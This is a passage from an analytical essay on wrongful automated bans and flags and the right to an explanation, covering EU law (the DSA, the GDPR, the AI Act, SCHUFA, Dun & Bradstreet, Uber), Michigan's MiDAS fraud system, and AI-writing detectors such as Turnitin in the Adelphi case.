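The Commission has punished other failures more severely. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the Act. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists misleading paid checkmarks and an inadequate archive of advertisements among X's violations. The fine did not concern missing reasons or poor appeals.

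If the platform rejects a complaint, Article 21 lets the user take it to an independent dispute body that a national regulator has certified. The body should normally decide within 90 days and may charge the user at most a nominal fee. If it sides with the user, the platform pays the body's fees. The platform must cooperate in good faith but does not have to follow the decision, and the user can still go to court.

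An outside body can correct a false alarm only if it sees what the monitor flagged. The user can often supply a public post, but the material is much harder to obtain when the platform has deleted the account, or when the accusation concerns a suspected child-abuse image that the platform may not be free to pass on. The body would then have to rely largely on the platform's description of it.

### What the companies report about errors

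Article 15 requires yearly reports on moderation, including complaints, the use of automation, and indicators of the automation's accuracy and possible rate of error. It does not specify which error rate, so a company could report either its false-positive rate or the share of its flags that were wrong.

OpenAI gave neither kind of number in its report for 2024. In the section on accuracy, it wrote that a new version of its moderation model had improved by 42% on the "area under precision recall curve". This score summarises how precision changes across all thresholds as a detector catches more violations, and a perfect detector scores 1. If the 42% is a relative gain, the score might have risen from 0.30 to 0.43 or from 0.60 to 0.85. In either case, users could not work out from the score how many flags are wrong at the threshold OpenAI uses.

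OpenAI also wrote that the violations that can lead to account closure typically come from manual review by trained staff. This review gives some protection against false alarms. But if an employee confirms a wrong flag, the user loses the account through a human decision, and the mistake may never count towards the automated system's error rate in the report.

OpenAI reported its 2025 figures in the EU's standard templates and explained its counting method in the cover letter. It recorded warnings as suspensions of service, so the number of suspensions overstates how many people lost access. It counted two actions if it both removed an item and closed the account. It received no orders from EU governments to remove content or provide information.

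The response times need similar care, because for each broad category OpenAI took the median of its subcategories' medians, without weighting by volume. If one subcategory had 10,000 reports with a median response time of one hour, and another had ten reports with a median of 99 hours, the category's figure would be 50 hours, even though OpenAI had handled about half of the reports within an hour.

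Anthropic's first report, published in February 2026, covers May to December 2025 and uses the standard templates, which Anthropic calls "not always suitable" for a service like Claude.ai. The report includes web addresses that the company's search supplier blocked on Anthropic's instructions. A total of automated actions could therefore combine blocked websites with closed accounts, although wrongly blocking a website is a very different mistake from wrongly banning a person.

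The overview gives no error rate for Anthropic's classifiers. Readers cannot work one out by comparing the report with Anthropic's worldwide counts of bans and overturns, because the two cover different periods, places and features. If private chats fall outside the part of Claude.ai that Anthropic reports on, the Act may not require it to publish how often its monitors wrongly flag them.

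## European data-protection rulings on explaining automated decisions

Someone banned over a private chat may be unable to use the Digital Services Act's complaint procedure. But the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, whether public or private, including prompts saved under a user's account. Two of its articles may entitle a banned user to an explanation of how the monitor reached its result.

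### What Articles 22 and 15 require

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person reach a human, give their view and contest the decision.

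Article 15 lets people ask a company what data it holds about them. If the company makes automated decisions that Article 22 covers, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". This phrase could mean anything from the source code to a sentence about which factors matter. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), has since ruled on what the information must contain. A Dutch appeal court has ruled on how much an employee must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated.

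### When a score counts as the decision

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) is usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency in the case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked the agency to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculates scores, but refused to disclose the factors or their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

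Software had calculated the credit score, so the dispute was over whether the score counted as a decision. The CJEU held that calculating a score is an automated decision under Article 22 when a lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score leads banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

The CJEU also considered what would happen if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. The applicant would be unable to get the explanation they were entitled to, because the agency would not have to explain its logic and the lender generally does not know how the agency calculated the score.

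According to the ruling, Article 22 is a prohibition in principle that applies even if nobody invokes it. A company must therefore qualify for an exception before it makes any decision the article covers.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, notes that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks use it. The same detector's flags could therefore count as decisions at one AI company but not at another. They would resemble SCHUFA's score if staff closed the account after 95% of flags, but not if staff read each conversation and dismissed half the flags. The comparison is imperfect because SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations. A company that runs its own monitor can find out how it works, so there is less danger that nobody can explain the result.

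### What the explanation must contain

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a woman, CK, who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not afford it. The Austrian data-protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment, and in October 2019 an Austrian court found the agency's explanation inadequate. Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". According to the information she received, her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the automated assessment.

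Another Austrian court, which had to enforce the order, asked an expert what CK should receive. The expert wanted her to have the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have had to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check this information.

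The CJEU instead held that CK can require the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and the company must explain the calculation even if it is complex. The CJEU suggested that, for profiling like this, a counterfactual explanation of how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

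The CJEU based this standard on the purpose of the right, which is to help people understand the reasons for a decision well enough to contest it properly. The table applies the standard to the developer in Portugal, using invented replies and assuming that the operator's software closed her account without human involvement.

| Reply to the developer | Would it meet the standard? |
|---|---|
| "Your final score was 0.55 × 3.4 + 0.45 × 1.6 = 2.59, which was above our threshold." | No. She cannot tell what the numbers measure. |
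| "We gave equal weight to several signals from your account." | No. She does not learn which data the operator used, and the claim may be untrue. |
| "You did not show that the site's owner had agreed to the test." | Only if the missing permission actually affected the result. |
| "We used your request of 2 December and three earlier flags. A classifier trained on examples of attacks scored the request. With five wrong passwords instead of a list of common ones, your account would have stayed open." | Probably, if the operator has tested the last sentence. |

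The words "actually applied" matter most when a language model writes the explanation for a verdict, because it may leave out what changed the verdict. An operator that forwards the explanation unchecked may repeat Dun & Bradstreet's mistake by giving the user a clear but inaccurate account of how the decision was made.

An operator can meet most of the ruling's standard by stating what data its classifier received and testing altered requests. The ruling does not require the operator to know what each part of the classifier does.

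Companies can also object that the information contains trade secrets or another person's data. The CJEU held that the company must then give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The GDPR therefore does not allow an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. An AI company might convince a court that its threshold or its list of warning signals should stay secret, but it could not decide this itself by citing security reasons.

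This weighing may take years. The CJEU ruled more than five years after CK won in the Austrian court, and it still left the Austrian court to determine what she should receive. A developer suspended for seven days needs an explanation much sooner.

### Fraud flags at Uber and Ola

Three linked rulings from April 2023 deal with situations closer to a ban from an AI service. Drivers had sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided largely in the drivers' favour. In one of the cases, Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, three of them received a message without specific details, while the fourth learned what behaviour had led to the closure. Uber told all four that its decision was final.

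Uber argued that people had made these decisions. It said its software only raised a fraud signal, which a specialised team then investigated, and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account. In 2021 a lower court accepted this as "meaningful human intervention", according to the law firm De Clercq. That ruling would have supported operators whose staff follow a similar procedure, but the appeal court overturned it.

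The appeal court found that the review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court (2023), a group of London barristers. Uber had not given three of the drivers a chance to express their point of view. It had interviewed the fourth driver before closing his account, and BDK Advokati reports that the court therefore found it plausible enough that a human had actually been involved. His claim about automated decision-making failed for that reason.

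The lower court accepted Uber's general description of its procedure, but the appeal court looked at what had happened to each driver. An operator that wants to rely on human review should therefore record what the reviewer read in each case and whether the user had a chance to respond. The reviewer may not always need to talk to the user, since the flagged conversation sometimes contains the innocent explanation.

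Uber also objected that the requested data contained trade secrets about its anti-fraud processes. According to Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, the court did not accept this as a reason to withhold information needed to explain the decisions. Under the later Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a court can still protect particular details, but it must weigh the interests in each case.

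In the Ola case, drivers asked for information about the company's "fraud probability score", their "earning profile" and how the company allocated trips, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Metikoš (2023) writes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a legal commentary on all three rulings, that the court largely granted their requests. Users of AI services might want to make a similar request before they lose an account, because a record of violations can build up over months.

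The Uber drivers won on appeal but did not immediately get their explanation. In October 2023, a court confirmed that Uber had failed to comply with the ruling. The drivers' union, ADCU, put the resulting penalties at €584,000.

A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000, according to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026). The authority found that Uber's software had deactivated drivers without warning or human involvement. Some drivers lost access temporarily after the software flagged them for possible fraud, for example because they appeared to have taken detours to inflate fares. Others permanently lost their accounts because of low customer ratings, according to CNA's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

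Uber denies that software ever made permanent deactivation decisions and says the temporary suspensions were usually brief. It also says it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, a figure that leaves out other years and the fraud suspensions. Uber says it stopped the temporary fraud suspensions in 2021 and the deactivations based on ratings in 2022 (Nairametrics, *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions*, 2026). The company has appealed, so a court may still reduce or cancel the fine (Rijo, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, 2026).

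The temporary suspensions are the more useful comparison for AI services. The authority treated even these as significant decisions, which makes it harder for an operator to argue that a restriction falls outside Article 22 just because it is short. But the comparison is limited because many chatbot users, unlike Uber drivers, would not immediately lose income if they were cut off.

### Whether losing an AI account is significant enough

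The GDPR protects only individuals, so Belo could not have used Article 22 to demand an explanation for its company-wide ban, even if it had been based in the EU. Each employee who lost an account might have had a claim, but would have had to show that the ban affected them personally.

A user's best argument is that she depends on the account. A freelance programmer may be unable to finish paid work without the tools and conversations stored in it, which puts her in a similar position to an Uber driver. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect. CK had been refused only a €10-a-month phone contract, and the CJEU ruled on her case on the assumption that Article 22 applied. It did not have to decide whether the refusal was significant enough, so the case helps the programmer only a little.

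An operator can answer that the programmer can switch to a competitor the same afternoon. A bad credit score can lead one bank after another to refuse a loan, but a ban from Claude does not stop anyone from using ChatGPT. If losing any online account were enough, the word "significantly" would exclude very little. This argument is convincing for a chatbot account opened last week, but less so for a Google account, because a competitor cannot restore ten years of email.

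The table estimates how a court might assess different restrictions if software alone imposed them.

| Restriction | Significant enough? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| One blocked reply, or one request sent to a weaker model | Probably not | The user can usually rephrase the request or use another service |
| Closure of a new, free chatbot account | Probably not | The user can easily replace it |
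| Seven-day suspension of a freelancer's programming tool | Uncertain | She may lose income, but could switch tools |
| Closure of an account with years of mail and photographs | Probably | The user may be unable to replace the contents or reach other services |
| Closure for suspected child exploitation | Probably | The accusation may frighten the user and lead to a police investigation |

An operator could also argue that Article 22 does not apply because its classifier assesses text, whereas the GDPR's preamble describes decisions that evaluate "personal aspects" of someone. This argument is weak because Article 22 covers automated processing "including profiling", so a decision does not have to be based on a profile. It is weaker still if the operator combines the classifier's score with the user's past violations, because the operator is then assessing that person's behaviour.

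### Whether a quick human click is enough

Suppose an employee sees the developer's name, the label "cyber misuse" and the score 0.93, and clicks "confirm" ten seconds later. The developer's lawyer could cite the Amsterdam appeal ruling to argue that the decision was still solely automated, because the employee had no information that could have changed the result. The lawyer could also cite SCHUFA to argue that if employees almost always follow the score, calculating it was the real decision, even though a person confirmed it.

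The operator's best answer is that a quick review can be genuine. An experienced reviewer may need only ten seconds to recognise an account that has sent the same fraudulent message 500 times. If the monitor is accurate, careful reviewers will agree with it most of the time, so a high rate of agreement does not prove they are careless.

The rate at which reviewers confirm flags is much stronger evidence of the quality of their review when combined with the monitor's precision. Suppose reviewers confirm 980 of 1,000 flags. If precision is 15%, only 150 flags are correct, so the reviewers must have confirmed at least 830 wrong ones. If precision is 98%, reviewers who made no mistakes would also confirm 980. An operator could test its reviewers by mixing in cases already known to be innocent and counting how many they clear. A court could use the results to judge the quality of the review instead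 of guessing from its speed.

If an employee makes the real decision to ban a user, the ban falls outside Article 22, and the user probably loses the right under Article 15(1)(h) to an explanation of the monitor's logic. A user may therefore learn less about the classifier after a careful human review than after a ban with no review at all. The user may still be entitled to a statement of reasons under the Digital Services Act.

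People also still have the general right to see their data. In Dun & Bradstreet, the CJEU observed that CK could use this right to obtain the credit profile the agency had created about her. A banned user could use the same reasoning to request the flags, scores and violation history attached to the account, although the operator could object that disclosure would harm others' rights. If the records showed three flags from the same afternoon, for example, the user would have some idea which activity to review.

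### Whether an exception allows the ban

Even if Article 22 covers a ban, the operator can defend it under one of the exceptions. The most obvious is that automated bans are necessary to perform its contracts with users, because people could not review every ban.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Reviewing each ban for five minutes would have taken roughly 950,000 hours, or about 1,050 full-time staff. But only some of these users were in the EU, and many of the bans probably had no significant effect because they closed fake or barely used accounts. Spending 20 minutes on each of the 398,000 appeals would have taken about 150 people. This volume is a good reason to let software close obvious spam accounts, but a weaker reason to let it decide serious bans alone.

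The preamble also mentions automated decisions to prevent fraud or keep a service secure, but only where a law expressly authorises them, and a company's own usage policy is not such a law. An operator that relies on a contract or on consent must also offer human review if the user asks. Offering an appeal after an automated ban is not enough on its own, because the ban must still fall under an exception.

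### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a set of amendments called the digital omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal would also have clarified that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, so an AI company would no longer have needed to show that human review was impractical.

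National governments negotiate such proposals in the Council of the EU, which produced a first compromise text in February 2026. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft of that text no longer contained the change to Article 22. The Council then prepared a second compromise text for a meeting on 24 April. The present wording of Article 22 continues to apply unless both the Council and the European Parliament adopt an amendment.

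### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act (2024) creates a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations". It applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. The decision does not have to be solely automated, so the right would still apply if a person approved it.

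Article 86 is much narrower in another respect, because it covers only systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes certain systems in education, employment, credit, policing and migration. It excludes the systems listed for critical infrastructure. Software that helps decide whether to end someone's work contract is on the list, so a driver in a future case like Uber's might benefit. A monitor that checks chatbot users for misuse is not on the list in its own right, so Article 86 would not normally help someone banned from ChatGPT or Claude. Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

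The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86 and for most of the rules on the listed systems. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the agreement on a separate AI omnibus, which changed the timetable for high-risk systems. The omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the duties for the listed uses to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

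On a cautious reading, people cannot count on using the right in Article 86 of the Act before 2 December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and the postponed chapter contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. Someone could argue that the right has applied since 2 August 2026, because Article 86 itself is outside the postponed chapter. According to Digital Policy Alert, the omnibus agreement also set a new date for Article 26(11), which requires organisations to tell people when they use a listed high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. Until that provision applies, people may not know that there was an AI system to ask about.

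## When the institution that acts cannot explain a vendor's detector

Lenders like the one in the SCHUFA case generally cannot explain the scores they rely on, and the United States has no general law like the GDPR to address this. In two American disputes, one about unemployment benefits and one about a student's essay, institutions punished people because of software that an outside company had built.

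### How MiDAS turned a wage record into a fraud finding

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to look for fraud. One contractor, CSG Government Solutions, helped plan and manage the project, and another, FAST Enterprises, built the software. Until August 2015, the agency could use MiDAS to accuse people of fraud, find them guilty and start collecting money from them without any employee looking at the case.

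Judge Alice Batchelder describes the process in her partial dissent in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a case in the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan. An investigation started when a former employer objected to a claim, or when someone's benefits did not fit their wage records. These records were quarterly, so MiDAS spread each quarter's wages evenly over 13 weeks. In Batchelder's example, a woman receives benefits in January, then finds a job and earns $1,300 in March. MiDAS treats her as having earned $100 in every week of the quarter, which makes her honest January claims look false.

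MiDAS then sent her a questionnaire. The form listed the penalties for intentional false statements but did not contain the word "fraud". One question was whether she had intentionally given false information, but answering "no" had no effect on the result. Another was why she had believed she was entitled to benefits, and her choice among eight answers determined what happened next.

| Her answer | Result |
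|---|---|
| She needed the money, or someone else had filed or certified the claim for her | Fraud |
| No reply within ten days | Fraud |
| She had not yet been paid, had reported her net pay, had misunderstood the form, or thought her employer would report her earnings | Overpayment by mistake, which she had to repay |
| "Other" | The case left the automatic process |

None of the listed answers let her say that she had qualified for the benefits. According to a federal investigation, most of the automatic fraud findings were against people who had not replied. Many had probably never seen the questionnaire, because MiDAS searched records going back up to six years and mailed to whatever address was in its database. The post office returned thousands of letters as undeliverable.

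The penalty was four times the benefits, on top of repayment and interest, so a $400 overpayment could become a debt of $3,232 after four years. Patti Cahoo, one of the people who sued, discovered she supposedly owed $34,475 when she checked her credit report before filing for bankruptcy. The agency's letters gave a phone number for questions, but state auditors found that it left more than 90% of the calls unanswered. People who appealed could arrive at the hearing without knowing what they had to disprove, because the agency's records were not available there.

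### What the state found when it checked

The best-known figure about MiDAS is an error rate of 93%, which the Associated Press (2017) attributed to a state review that Michigan congressman Sander Levin had requested. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) reports that the state's unemployment agency later finished re-examining every unappealed fraud finding from the period.

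| Fraud findings reviewed | Cases | Reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review of findings made by computer | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| All unappealed findings made by computer | 40,195 | about 34,200 | 85% |
| Unappealed findings that began with the computer but involved staff | 22,589 | about 9,900 | 44% |

The Sixth Circuit relied on the 93% figure in 2019 and attributed it to the state's Auditor General. But the trial court, the Eastern District of Michigan, noted in its *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* that the plaintiffs' lawyers had taken the figure from news articles, and that the state had never produced the auditor's report they cited. The final review supports a figure almost as high. If the first batch is part of the 40,195, about 74% of the remaining computer findings were also wrong.

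These percentages count only mistaken findings of fraud. In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not meant to deceive anyone. A mismatch in wage records can reveal an overpayment, but it provides little evidence of intent. Even the Sixth Circuit majority, which ruled for the agency's supervisors, wrote that it made no sense to let a computer program decide a question that depended on intent.

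Other people had not been overpaid at all. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) reported that by May 2017 it had reversed 6,872 of the findings that involved staff, and it traced 72% of those reversals to averaged quarterly wages. The averaging also helps explain why human involvement did not prevent more of the errors, because an employee who sees only the averaged wages has the same false evidence that the software used.

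The review is unusually informative because it covered people who had not appealed. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, and the agency reversed about 70% of the rest. Many of these people had not known they had anything to appeal, so not appealing was not evidence of guilt. The 70% figure can't be applied to Anthropic's unappealed bans, because they probably include a larger share of plain abuse.

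### What due process required

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states from depriving people of life, liberty or property without due process of law. Unemployment benefits count as property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must give people adequate notice of its reasons, and a chance to answer them, before it stops their welfare payments. Courts decide how much process a case requires by weighing the person's interest, the risk of error, the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost.

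Applying this test, the Eastern District of Michigan found the MiDAS questionnaire clearly inadequate. The agency had told people that there was a "question of eligibility" but not what information had raised it, so they could not respond intelligently. Unemployed people had a great deal to lose. The agency gained almost nothing by withholding its grounds, and adding a basic reason to a form letter would have cost little.

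The agency could have written to the woman in Batchelder's example: "Your employer reported that you earned $1,300 between January and March. You also claimed benefits in January. In which weeks did you work?" She could have settled the matter with a payslip. Nobody would have had to explain the software, because the flag came from a wage record and a simple rule.

Michigan gave better reasons before it automated the work. One claimant, Hyon Pak, received an older form warning him that his employer had supplied enough evidence to show an overpayment and support a finding of fraud. The agency also told him that his employer said he had failed to report to work. The court dismissed Pak's claim partly because this form had told him what he was accused of.

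Due process would not help someone whose account OpenAI closes, because the amendment normally restricts only states, not private companies. Section 1983, the federal statute under which Cahoo sued, likewise covers people who act under state authority. A contractor can fall under it by helping a state do its work, which is why CSG and FAST had to defend themselves. A chatbot user has to rely on the company's contract or a statute such as the Digital Services Act.

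### Who answered for MiDAS

The agency was best placed to explain the flags, since it had the wage records and had approved the rules. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed its policy group, testified that he had recommended against the decision trees that led to fraud findings. CSG had recommended a clearer questionnaire that mentioned fraud in its title and estimated how much the person might owe. The agency did not adopt either recommendation.

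However, CSG had also recommended spreading wages over the quarter in some cases, and the state had relied on its expertise to write the requirement that the system decide cases without staff. FAST argued that it had only followed the agency's directions. The trial court quoted the Sixth Circuit's remark in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) that "MiDAS did not create itself". It rejected FAST's defence and held that a jury could find both companies partly responsible.

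In 2023, the Sixth Circuit granted qualified immunity to the two supervisors who were still defendants, including Geskey. Qualified immunity protects officials from paying damages unless earlier law had made it clear that their conduct was illegal. The judges disagreed about when the harm had occurred. The majority said it occurred when the state took the plaintiffs' money, months or years after the finding, and that no earlier case had established that the notices and appeals in between were inadequate. Judge Batchelder thought the finding itself was the harm, because MiDAS had issued it before the plaintiffs had a proper chance to respond. The claims against FAST and CSG were still pending then.

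A separate class action, *Bauserman*, targeted the agency itself. In July 2022, Michigan's highest court ruled 4–3 that people could claim damages from the state if it violated their due-process rights and the law provided no other remedy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). Three months later, the state agreed to pay $20 million. A judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the lawsuit began.

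About 3,000 people share that money, according to Carr (2024) in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. That averages less than $7,000 each, before any legal fees. The agency said about 40,000 people were wrongly accused, but the settlement covered only those who paid, or lost their tax refunds, without a chance to be heard, according to Michigan Public (2023). Someone who spent months fighting a false accusation but kept her money would receive nothing from it.

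The agency had separately promised refunds of $20.8 million after its review. These came partly from its penalty and interest fund, which had grown from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to SBAM, a Michigan small-business association. MiDAS penalties had helped to fill that fund.

### Why Vanderbilt switched off its detector

Michigan's agency withheld its reasons, but a university that buys a detector of AI-written text may have none to give. Turnitin, whose software many universities use to check essays, has long offered a plagiarism checker that shows a student's passage next to the source it matches, so a teacher can compare the two. Turnitin's AI detector, launched in April 2023, gives a percentage and marks suspect passages, but there is no original to compare them with.

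Vanderbilt University in Tennessee disabled Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023. It complained that Turnitin had switched the feature on with less than a day's notice and had not explained how it worked, except to say that it looked for patterns common in AI writing. Vanderbilt also calculated that, at the claimed false-positive rate of 1%, the detector could have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers the university submitted to Turnitin in 2022.

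That estimate assumes that students wrote all 75,000 papers themselves. Suppose instead that AI had written 10% of them and that the detector caught 85% of those. It would produce 6,375 correct flags and 675 false alarms, a precision of about 90%. That is far better than MiDAS's precision, and a teacher would have good reason to look into a flagged paper. But if a university punished every flagged student without further evidence, about one in ten of those punishments would still be wrong.

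Turnitin sensibly warns teachers not to use the score as the sole basis for action against a student, but the teacher must still justify an accusation that began with a score only Turnitin can explain. Switching off the detector avoids this problem but means missing some cheating. It may also lead teachers to rely on their own impression that an essay is too good, which has no measured error rate.

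### How often these detectors are wrong

A single false-positive rate can hide large differences between students. In 2023, Liang and colleagues at Stanford University tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of these essays, but they made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. The researchers' explanation was that the detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and that people writing in a second language often choose common words.

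Turnitin was not among the seven detectors, so the result does not contradict its 1% figure. But the result shows why a university needs figures for its own students. If a detector wrongly flagged 61% of one group's honest papers, and the other numbers in the Vanderbilt example stayed the same, only about 13% of the flags in that group would be correct.

More recent detectors can be much better. In 2025, Jabarian and Imas of the University of Chicago tested three commercial detectors and one open-source model on texts of different kinds and lengths. The best, Pangram, had false-positive and false-negative rates close to zero. The claim that nobody can reliably detect AI writing is therefore out of date, at least for texts written entirely by a person or entirely by a model. But these results don't establish what a flag means when a student has written an essay and then accepted a program's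 corrections.

### The ruling against Adelphi University

Orion Newby was a first-year student at Adelphi, a private university in New York, and took part in its support programme for autistic students. In November 2024 he submitted a history essay he had worked on with a tutor from the programme. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero and reported him for using AI. *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), a trial-level decision of the New York Supreme Court, Nassau County, describes what followed.

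Oelze's main evidence was a Turnitin score of 100%, which is easily misread as certainty. The score means that Turnitin's software classified all of the text as AI-written. Oelze also reported that Newby had admitted using Grammarly, a writing aid that corrects text and can generate it. Newby denied using AI to write the essay. His parents ran it through two other detectors, including Grammarly's own, and both gave a 0% chance that AI had written it. At least one of the three tools was wrong, but the scores do not show which.

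Adelphi's academic integrity officer, Michael Lacombe, then notified Newby that Oelze had found him responsible and that he had to attend a plagiarism workshop. The next day Oelze wrote to Newby that he had expected Lacombe's team to "make their own decision". Lacombe had relied on the professor, who had relied on Turnitin, and each man apparently thought the other was deciding. Two days after Newby appealed, Lacombe replied that faculty members had reviewed the report and that Oelze's evidence and reasoning "meet our standards of evidence". He did not explain what those standards were or why the other detectors' results did not matter.

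On 28 January 2026, Judge Randy Sue Marber annulled the finding as "without valid basis and devoid of reason". She held that Oelze's email had at least weakened the accusation on which everything else depended. Lacombe had also failed to consider the results from the two other detectors. Adelphi's code of conduct promised Newby an adviser of his choice, but Adelphi had not let him consult one. The officer who issued the finding had also decided the appeal, which made the right to appeal meaningless.

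Marber did not rule on whether Turnitin's detector was reliable or whether Newby had used AI. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that the court found he had not used AI, which goes further than the decision. She also did not require anyone to explain the score. A university could comply with her ruling by hearing the student's evidence, having a different person decide the appeal and giving a reasoned answer, without knowing how the detector works.

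Because Adelphi is private, Newby could not rely on constitutional due process. New York courts ask only whether a private university followed its own rules and had a rational basis for its decision. Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) points out that American courts have generally been reluctant to overturn such decisions. A student suspended from a public school has a stronger claim, because the US Supreme Court held in *Goss v. Lopez* (1975) that a school must explain its evidence to a student who denies the charge.

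Schools can defend a punishment more easily when they have evidence they can explain without the vendor's help. In November 2024, a federal court in Massachusetts refused to order a public high school to lift its punishment of a student accused of using AI. Turnitin had flagged his work, but the teacher had also checked the document's revision history, which showed that he had spent much less time on the assignment than his classmates had, and had found citations to books that did not exist. The student could respond to both points without knowing how Turnitin's detector worked.

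Only Turnitin could have explained the 100% score in Newby's case, but it was not a party to the lawsuit, and the judgment does not record anyone asking it for an explanation. Newby put his objections to Lacombe, who could have explained why Adelphi trusted the score but did not. His parents hired a lawyer because a second offence could have led to expulsion. The judge cancelled the penalty and ordered Adelphi to clear his record, but did not grant his request to be reimbursed for tuition and costs.

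## Whether operators owe reasons, and what secrecy can excuse

Newby could hold Adelphi to its code of conduct, which promised students an adviser and an appeal. AI companies promise their users less, and outside the EU few laws require them to explain a ban. They may still have a moral duty to explain it, which philosophers and legal scholars have defended on several grounds. A company could answer most of these arguments by pointing out that its customers are free to leave.

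### Reasons that let people defend themselves

Vredenburgh (2022) argues in *The Right to Explanation* that people have an interest in "informed self-advocacy". They need to be able to influence the rules they live under, plan their behaviour around them and challenge mistakes, which they can't do if they have to guess what the rules are. This interest gives them a right to explanations only if explanations protect it better than the alternatives and the burden is tolerable for everyone affected.

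She has fairly simple explanations in mind. To let someone challenge a decision, the institution states the rule and why it applies. Her example is Australian welfare software that spread people's yearly income evenly over the year, much as MiDAS did with quarterly wages. After campaigners publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debts without learning how the software had processed their own cases.

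Evidence without an explanation is often useless to a layperson. Vredenburgh describes Kyle Behm, who was rejected for a series of service jobs and learned from a friend that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint, but most applicants don't have a parent with legal training. A developer who learns only that she scored 0.93 for cyber misuse is in much the same position. Vredenburgh therefore wants institutions to provide free experts, like the caseworkers who tell welfare claimants which signature is missing. Support staff at an AI company could fill this role if they could see the flagged message and were allowed to discuss it.

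Vredenburgh limits the right to explanation to hierarchical institutions, public or private, that people cannot realistically avoid. The right probably doesn't cover a chatbot account that someone can replace in an afternoon. She also thinks personalised explanations matter less if banks use several different credit-scoring models, and the same could apply to a market with several AI companies.

But a competitor may make the same mistake, because companies can use the same list of known illegal images or download the same classifier. A recruiter whose candidates' résumés mention "exploit development" might lose one account after another. Moving to a competitor also does not undo a report to the police.

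Customers can leave over false alarms only if they know about them. The Codex users whom OpenAI silently rerouted did not know, and someone choosing between two chatbots can seldom compare their false-positive rates. Even if customers know, the threat of leaving puts little pressure on the operator. In the worked example from the first section, the 4,995 wrongly flagged people hold 0.5% of the service's accounts, and if the operator has banned them, it has already chosen to lose their business.

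### Reasons that make power legitimate

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that companies owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only secondarily to the person affected. He is concerned with power that governs people by setting and enforcing an institution's norms. When the stakes are high, such power is legitimate only if reasonably competent citizens can find out whether the right people are using it in the right way. Lazar calls this the publicity requirement.

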